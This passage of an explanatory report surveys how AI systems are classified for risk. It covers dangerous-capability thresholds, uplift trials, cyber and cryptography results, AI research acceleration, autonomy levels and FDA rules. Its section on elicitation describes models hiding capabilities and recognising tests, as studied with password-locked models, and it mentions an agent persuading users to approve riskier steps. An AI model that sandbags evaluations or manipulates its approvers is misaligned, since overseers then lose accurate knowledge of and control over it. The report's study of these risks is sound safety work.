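Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to do badly in complex dealings with people, though they say researchers still need to demonstrate this. Morris and colleagues think extreme risks are most likely to emerge at the two highest levels of general AI, where a system might deceive its operators because it outperforms them at so many things. Todd likewise expects AI with a narrower range of abilities than a human's to remain a tool. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, combines generality with autonomy and intelligence in a single criterion.

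This argument is convincing for the protein-structure predictor. It doesn't apply to the airline's baggage assistant, whose model may have all the abilities the argument relies on. The argument is also about taking control, which is harder than escaping human control. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without persuading anyone or understanding anything about people, and its author may be unable to stop it. A narrow system that was very good at breaking into computers might escape human control in the same way, even though it could not take control of a country.

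The argument also does not cover misuse, because the user can supply whatever the system lacks. Morris and colleagues expect the risks from narrow systems to come more from how people use them.

### A drug-discovery generator in reverse

The best-known example of such a risk comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs. Conference organisers had asked it for a presentation on how drug-discovery AI could be misused. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company's researchers prepared.

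The company's generator proposes molecules, and predictive models score them. Normally a molecule gains points if it seems likely to act on a disease and loses points if it seems likely to be toxic. The researchers reversed the penalty so that molecules gained points for predicted toxicity. The generator then proposed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, in under six hours according to Tech Brew (2022).

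The generator was narrow in its data, abilities and interface, so it is a direct counterexample to the claim that narrow systems are safe. It also shows why developers can't leave out the dangerous part. To steer chemists away from poisons, software has to predict which molecules are poisonous, and anyone can use the same predictions to look for them.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from one author's university, describes the work as a thought experiment that became a "computational proof". The researchers proved that the software could search for poisons, but they did not make or test the new molecules. The toxicity was therefore a prediction, and such predictions can be badly wrong for molecules unlike those the model learned from. Some of the candidates may be impossible to make, or may fall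 apart once made. A weapon would also need ingredients, equipment, skilled people and a means of delivery, none of which the software provided.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, partly because the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents. This is a good objection to the idea that a list of 40,000 molecules brings a terrorist much closer to an attack. If known agents would serve just as well, and the hard part is making them, the generator gives little uplift, meaning an increase in the chance of success over other available means. The objection is weaker for a government with its own chemists, which could make new substances and might want ones that inspectors don't recognise.

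### From molecules to genomes

Later work on biological design includes the laboratory steps missing in 2022. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

These viruses don't infect people, and doctors may one day use similar ones against bacteria that resist antibiotics. The researchers started from a small and very well studied virus, so the result doesn't mean that a model can design any virus on request. Still, it shows that a model that can't hold a conversation can help design something that reproduces. Unlike a poison, a virus that spread among humans could reach many more people than those first exposed.

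Evo's developers tried to reduce this risk by further narrowing the training data to exclude the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. This should make the model worse at designing such viruses. But the weights of Evo 2, the 2025 version, are public, so someone with the missing genomes and enough skill could train the model on them.

Design models also lack a chatbot's ability to refuse a request that mentions a weapon. A typical design model receives a sequence or a list of desired properties with no statement of the user's purpose, so any check on that purpose has to happen elsewhere.

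Managed access is one way to do this. The developer keeps control of the model and decides who may use it, with stricter checks for more hazardous tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, has proposed it for biological AI. Google DeepMind did something similar with AlphaFold 3 in November 2024. It published the code but gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied for them, and it barred commercial use.

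Managed access may suit specialised models better than general ones. Specialised models are mostly used by scientists at institutions that can vouch for them, while a chatbot company can't vet hundreds of millions of customers individually. But specialised models are often much cheaper to train than frontier models, so people refused access to one may turn to another. Restrictions also make it harder for other scientists to check published results, and could shut out those at less well-known institutions.

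### Drexler's AI services

Even if narrow systems need safeguards, they might still let people avoid building a general agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, made this case in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals, and proposed looking instead at the systems AI developers produce, which perform tasks for people. He called this alternative "comprehensive AI services".

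*AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a service as delivering a bounded result, using bounded resources in a bounded time. Translating a book is an example. The customer wants one translated text, pays for a certain amount of computing, and expects the translation by a certain date. "Make my company as rich as possible" is not a bounded task, because no result would finish it and more resources would always help.

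No single service has to be general. When no existing service can do a task, people can turn to services that develop new AI systems. Research and development consists of tasks such as proposing designs, writing code and running tests, so AI services can do more and more of it too. Together, the services could therefore learn to do almost anything, even though each did only its own job. Drexler argued that a general agent would offer no compelling advantage over such a group of services, and that services would give people more opportunities for control. For example, a customer could ask several independently built services for plans, have others look for faults in them, and then choose.

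A full set of narrow services may amount to a general system. Suppose a customer wants to open a bakery. One service studies the neighbourhood, another designs the kitchen and another fills in the permit applications. If the customer reads each result and decides what to order next, every service is assistive. But the customer could hire one more service to divide the goal into tasks, assign them, check the results and try something else when a permit is refused. This coordinator and the other services would then form a general agent, even though nobody trained a general model, because together they would choose actions for their effects across every kind of work the services can do.

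*From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Companies are a familiar precedent, since an aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner that no employee could build alone.

Drexler could answer that people don't have to use the coordinator, or can give it a small budget and a deadline. That is true, but the arrangement's safety then depends more on how people connect the services and what limits they set than on how narrow each service is.

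Developers now train one broad model and adapt it to many jobs instead of building many separate specialists, so services that customers buy separately may be the same model behind different interfaces. This weakens the proposal to have services check one another. If the same model writes and reviews a plan, it may well miss its own mistakes.

Bounds on each task may also do little to limit an agent whose tasks keep coming. When a personal agent checks the price of a television, that check is a small task with a clear end. But Dots take on continuing responsibilities, so another task always follows, and the user may never have set an end date.

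## Dangerous capabilities

The companies that build frontier models judge how dangerous a model is mostly by whether it can do certain harmful things, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. By this criterion, a chatbot that only prints text can be more dangerous than an agent that claims refunds on televisions.

"Capability" means what a system can do when someone prompts and equips it well, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons still has the capability if it would answer them expertly once a user got around the refusals. A dangerous capability is therefore a hazard (a potential source of harm) rather than a risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is.

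### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy describing the abilities they watch for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, grades models as High or Critical in three areas. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. In outline, a model crosses a threshold if it does the following:

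| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps people with basic training make known weapons. Critical: lets experts develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work itself | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
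| Cyberattack | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened systems, using flaws nobody knew of | No threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | High: helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Critical: automates research fully, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or could replace any Google team working on AI at similar cost |

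The policies would classify some systems differently. A company whose models improved three times as fast as before would be well past Anthropic's threshold for AI research but below OpenAI's, which is fivefold. Anthropic studies its models' hacking ability closely, but its policy doesn't specify a level of that ability that would require stronger protections.

Anthropic's two thresholds for weapons also concern different attackers. The lower one covers individuals or groups with roughly an undergraduate science degree. The higher one covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, for whom the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a new weapon requires. The weapons Anthropic has in mind would have consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, far beyond the 50 casualties in California's law.

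A company may still release a model that crosses its threshold for dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of Anthropic's policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if careful developers stop and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra despite rating it Critical for cybersecurity. The companies' thresholds therefore mark the point where a model needs more protection, whereas a ban rests on the stronger claim that nobody should build the model at all.

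### Uplift

Many of these thresholds depend on uplift, the difference that a system makes to someone's chance of success:

uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success with the best other means).

Suppose 500 people try to make a certain weapon. With textbooks and search engines, 20 of them (4%) succeed. With the AI system, 30 (6%) succeed. The uplift is two percentage points, or 10 more successes. This could be made to sound alarming by saying that the system raises the success rate by half. A rise from 40% to 42% would also mean 10 more successes, but it would raise the rate by only a twentieth.

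This calculation assumes the number of attempts stays the same. If the system also made the project look more feasible, so that 700 people tried, 42 would succeed.

The result also depends on what counts as "other means". OpenAI compares its amateurs with people who have the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares its well-funded team with one that has only the AI models of 2023. If the comparison is instead with everything available today, and one public model has already raised the chance of success from 4% to 6%, a second, equally good model has no uplift, although it would have had two points if it had come first. This makes sense for someone deciding whether withholding the second model would prevent anything. But if 20 successive releases each add a tenth of a point, they add two points in total, even though no single release looks significant. A baseline fixed in the past avoids this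 problem because it counts the total increase.

Researchers can measure uplift by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the measured uplift was slightly negative. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

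So few people finished that one more success in either group would have moved the result by over a percentage point. A trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6%. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Anthropic found a much larger effect on planning. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans scored 25% on average when people had only the internet and 63% when they also had the model. The scores measure the quality of a written plan, not anyone's chance of making a weapon. The results of the two trials are compatible if language models help much more with planning than with delicate manual work. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger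 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

Uplift is a more useful criterion for the two specialised test cases than agency or generality. A protein-structure predictor saves an expert time but gives an amateur almost no help, since a predicted shape is several difficult steps away from a weapon. Anthropic's higher threshold covers the stages from designing an agent, through testing and formulation, to dispersing it. The drug-discovery generator that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules performs the design stage, and by itself would probably stay below every threshold in the table. But for a government that already has chemists and laboratories, design may be the stage where help is most useful.

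### Finding flaws to repair them or to exploit them

In biology, developers can try to leave some knowledge out of a model, as Evo's did with viruses that infect people. This is much harder in cybersecurity because attack and defence share most of their steps.

Suppose a program sets aside memory for a name of 100 characters but never checks the length. Someone looking for flaws reads the code, notices the missing check, and confirms the problem by typing a longer name and watching the program crash. An attacker and a defender do the same work up to this point. The defender then adds the check, while the attacker works out which extra characters would make the computer run the attacker's commands.

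A model trained to repair software flaws but not to exploit them would be less useful to security teams, which also build working attacks to learn which of several hundred reported flaws are urgent. Repairs can also help an attacker, who can compare the program before and after an update, see what changed, and target computers whose owners haven't installed the update yet.

The same overlap exists in cryptography. HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in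 usage.

Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps. Halving the strength to 64 bits reduces that to about 2^64 steps, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

HAWK's designers withdrew it before anyone relied on it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, argues that the review process worked as it should. This is fair, but the outcome depended on who found the flaw and when. If criminals had found it after banks adopted HAWK, the same mathematics could have helped them forge signatures.

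More than one model has this ability. The Hacker News (2026) describes a test of 191 code-breaking tasks in which five models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes. Each also broke 6 to 12 full-strength schemes in a harder set.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published the strongest result on hacking in December 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, it reports that both OpenAI models took over a hardened, simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

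Some of the test conditions made the attack easier than a real one. No defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring capability but means that the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. Subject to these limits, the institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. Under the wording OpenAI published in August 2026, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. The institute's test bears more directly on the second route because its network was a simulation.

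Other tests also found rapid improvement. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that, earlier in 2026, a new version of Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's easier networks in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the previous version. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

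Developers can't easily separate harmful skills from useful ones, so OpenAI varies Astra's limits by user. OpenAI said at the model's release that it trains Astra to refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. The model may help one person and refuse another who makes the same request. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the limits, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded, so a determined attacker could get through by trying repeatedly.

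The thresholds apply to models, so Dots, which run on Astra, fall in the same class as a professional hacking tool built on Astra.

### From coding assistant to automated research

A coding assistant raises another problem when the programmer using it works for an AI company. The system is still assistive, because the programmer sets the task and reviews the result, but the company may use the code to train the assistant's successor. On a large enough scale, this kind of help speeds up AI development.

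Anthropic treats faster research as dangerous, even though it doesn't hurt anyone directly, because it could make all the other threats develop very quickly. That would leave less time to prepare safeguards.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Researchers also read, think and wait for experiments, so their research output need not have risen as much. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated how much it might have risen. In one standard economic model, if coding took half of researchers' time before AI, their output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Every economic model METR tried gave a factor above two, but all of them assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

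Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of progress in AI as a whole, which is harder to double. The company defines doubling as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. At double speed, the combined factor would be 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still grew only threefold, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

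Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the calculation to include the computing power needed for experiments on new algorithms. If researchers' work and computing power matter equally, and computing power doesn't change, then tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times as much work from researchers. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold, with a wide margin of error, because new ideas are getting harder to find.

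Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain, which seems to support the estimate, but people often misjudge how much AI speeds them up. When Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research showing that such answers are poorly calibrated.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure the acceleration. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. Scores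 on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

These figures don't show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought that it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the risk report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been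 crossed.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company had said a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Zinner also explains that it makes sense to count expectations because the research that caused faster progress is already over by the time benchmarks show it.

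A threshold of this kind is hard for anyone outside the company to apply. Testing the company's models isn't enough to tell whether it has crossed the threshold, because the answer depends on how the company uses them and how fast the next ones will improve. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable if faster progress is the danger, but the redactions mean the public has to trust Anthropic and METR about whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold it set itself.

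### What a failed test can't rule out

Tests give a lower bound on a model's capability. Success in a fair test proves that the model has an ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, set of tools or budget.

The code-breaking research shows that a test result can depend on how the model is prompted. Willison (2026) quotes the prompts that Anthropic's researchers gave the model. One researcher complained that models tend to treat such problems as impossible and don't try, so "they need a good amount of prompting". A tester who gave up after the first few replies would have recorded that the model couldn't solve the problem. The software around the model can also affect results, as it did for Astra's scores on unfamiliar games.

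Bad luck can also hide an ability. If a model breaks into a certain network in 5% of attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A tester who tries ten times will therefore probably see no successes, while an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 99.4% chance of at least one. At $168 per attempt, the median cost in the UK institute's test, a hundred attempts would cost $16,800.

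Testers can close much of the gap between what a model does in tests and what it can do through elicitation, which means trying to bring out its full capabilities. They can switch off refusals, supply good tools, have experts write the prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, and allow many attempts. They can also measure how the score changes as they put in more effort. If doubling the budget still raises the score a lot, the true capability is probably well above anything they have seen. If several different methods stop at the same level, the true capability is probably close to that level. A developer can usually do all this better than an attacker, because it has the weights, the computing power and the people who know the model best.

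Elicitation is harder if a model is hiding what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Greenblatt and colleagues studied a version of this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few good examples often restored it completely.

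That is encouraging, although a model that hid its abilities for its own reasons might be harder to unlock than one that researchers had locked for an experiment. The method also worked less reliably when the examples were poor. Testers can write good examples of skills that human experts have, but they could not have written any for the attack on HAWK, because no one had found it. They can still use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for whatever succeeds, but only if the model sometimes succeeds and they can recognise when it does. According to The Hacker News, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that one of Anthropic's code-breaking results was correct.

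Developers can respond to this uncertainty by treating a model as dangerous until tests give good reason to think otherwise. In August 2026, before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and began to prepare for it. This approach will overestimate some models, and more of them as testing gets harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are already getting harder to test.

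## Autonomy and human approval

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. A developer who is unsure what a model can do can still decide what it may do without permission. For example, the shop owner whose website kept slowing down could let the system read the server's records freely but require a click before it restarts anything. Under the proposal to draw the boundary by autonomy, the system is assistive if it waits for that click and may be dangerous if it doesn't.

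### Autonomy, agency and capability

Autonomy concerns who directs and approves a system's actions, agency concerns how the system selects them, and capability concerns what it can do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability.

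A system can have a lot of autonomy and little capability, or the reverse. A thermostat runs for years without anyone's approval, so it has a lot of autonomy, but it isn't an agent and can do only one thing. A frontier model that answers one question and then waits has very little autonomy, although it may be able to explain how to break into a bank. Feng and colleagues compare a program that can use only a calculator but works in the background all day without supervision with one that has many tools but repeatedly stops to consult its user. This second program has less autonomy but could do far more damage.

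Autonomy can also change much faster than capability. If the shop owner unticks a box marked "ask before restarting", the system's autonomy rises at once, but the model's abilities stay the same. A rule about what a system could do independently, such as the one in a recent British bill, is therefore a rule about capability.

### Five levels

For decades, engineers have graded automation by the human's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote undersea operation. The levels of driving automation are a better-known example.

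Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role. In their example for every level, a user asks the same agent, which can browse the web, run code and write documents, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand | Directs everything; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
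| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the work. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and the results, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's views along the way | Comments, asks for changes or pauses the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work and stops only when it needs a password, say, or consent to a consequential step | Supplies what is missing, and approves or rejects |
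| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

The model and its tools are the same at every level. This view differs from that of Morris and colleagues, whose scale of autonomy, according to *Defining AI Agents*, rises with their levels of generality. Both views are partly right, because a developer can keep a very capable agent at level 1, but an agent that fails at most tasks is of little use at level 5. Capability limits how much autonomy is useful, and the developer chooses a level within that limit.

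Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, and if it passes enough of them, it is rated level 5. Otherwise, a person gives approvals, then advice, then more active help until the agent reaches the pass mark, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. But this procedure partly measures capability, because an agent that can do every task alone would be rated level 5 even if its developer had designed it to consult the user whenever one was available.

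An independent body could use such tests to issue certificates that state the highest level at which an agent operates. A certificate would cover only one set of tools and one environment, so a developer who added a payment tool would have to apply again. It would also describe the agent's design and not how people use it, so an agent certified at level 4 would operate at something close to level 5 if its user approved every request without reading it.

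### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people increase as users give up more control to an agent. They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, but accept that the benefit depends on the task and on what those people do.

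The argument is convincing as a comparison between a system and a less supervised version of itself. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and a task takes 50 steps. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If a person checks each step and catches four mistakes out of five, the chance rises to 0.998^50, or about 90%.

A more autonomous system is not always more dangerous than a less autonomous one, as the calculator program shows. The definition of "semi-autonomous" is also hard to apply. A coding assistant routinely writes and executes its own code, so it counts as semi-autonomous only because of its constraints. If those constraints are loose enough, almost any agent could qualify.

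The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that human involvement doesn't always make a system safer. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they give two exceptions. A person may introduce errors if the information is too complicated for them to follow, and an agent in a closed simulation can't affect the outside world. They also point out that approval may add very little safety, since an agent that can earn money after a single click from its user carries similar risks to one that can do so by itself.

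Human review can be worthwhile even when it increases the number of errors, provided the errors it prevents are harmful enough compared with those it adds. In a hypothetical example, software makes 1,000 decisions and gets ten wrong. A reviewer catches five of those errors but also overrules 2% of the correct decisions, which adds about 20 new errors and raises the total from 10 to about 25. Now suppose each software error does ten times as much harm as each reviewer error, perhaps because wrongly rejecting a decision only causes a delay. If each reviewer error counts as one unit of harm, review reduces the total harm from 100 units to about 70.

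For catastrophic harm the ratio would be far higher than ten, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' position. A reviewer who is wrong most of the time is still valuable if they stop one disaster. But the approval step only adds delay if the reviewer can't recognise that disaster among many ordinary requests.

### Whether people catch the errors

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

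*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who received sound advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the advice was wrong, the loss on the affected cases was probably about twice as large.

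Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI system's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment measured how people respond to advice, so improvements in AI since 2023 don't by themselves make the result obsolete.

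Both experiments contained far more errors than a good system would make. Fewer errors in ordinary use would mean less harm overall, but people who have seen hundreds of correct suggestions in a row may be even less likely to notice a wrong one.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

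Human approval may therefore add less to routine accuracy as AI improves. The experiments are weaker evidence about catastrophes because they mostly scored ordinary judgements, counted every error equally, and did not test whether a person would refuse a plainly outrageous request. A user who misses a subtle misdiagnosis might still stop an agent from emptying a bank account. Feng and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that an agent with its own goals could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier steps.

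### A legal test of assistive software

American law already contains a test for assistive software in medicine. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes some programs that support clinical decisions out of the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate them as devices. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current guidance, lists four criteria. A program must meet all of them:

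1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements of the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
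4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

The last two criteria closely resemble the definition of an assistive system as one that leaves the decision to a person. Under the first, however, a program that analyses a scan is a device even if a radiologist carefully checks every result.

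The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with changes on 29 January. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it explains how the agency reads the law. To meet the third criterion, software should normally offer options, such as a ranked list of treatments, and not a single instruction. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency no longer intends to enforce the rules for devices. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

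To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that software explain in plain language its method, the data behind it and the results of its clinical validation, and point out what is missing or unusual in a patient's information. The professional needs enough time to use all this, so software for urgent decisions generally fails the criterion. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, gives the example of a program that estimates a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate the program if it predicts future risk in general, but does if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, because a doctor would have too little time to consider the reasons. An alarm for a life-threatening infection also fails the criterion.

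At the same briefing, an FDA official said that software built on a large language model can meet the fourth criterion if it enables independent review. That may be hard to establish, since a language model can write a persuasive justification for a wrong answer. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington expects developers of complex algorithms to have trouble being transparent without making the software hard to use.

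This test has an advantage over a general ban on autonomous systems, because software that fails it is still legal and the FDA can regulate it as a device. But the criteria concern what the maker intends and what the professional is able to review, so software could pass even if a hospital's doctors accept every recommendation in two seconds.

Doctors have questioned how much they can check. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety of medical devices that use generative AI. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

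The FDA may eventually grade such devices more finely. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI that proposes no change in policy but rates software on two scales. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the first runs from providing information to directing a person's action, acting with supervision, and acting without it. The second measures how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Software could then have more autonomy if its errors would do little harm.

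### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing how far it can gradually loosen human supervision of AI. In October 2026 it authorised a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

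Whether software is assistive can depend on the number of patients specified in a contract. Even if the software stays the same, it can assist a physician, who makes the decision, for the 100th patient and make the decision itself for the 101st. No professional sees a recommendation before that later decision, so the software could not meet the third and fourth federal criteria.

The pilot also fits awkwardly into the five levels. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the patient, but a physician gives the approval. If the physician counts as the user, the pilot begins at level 4 and then moves close to level 5, although a physician who finds a mistake afterwards can presumably still contact the patient.

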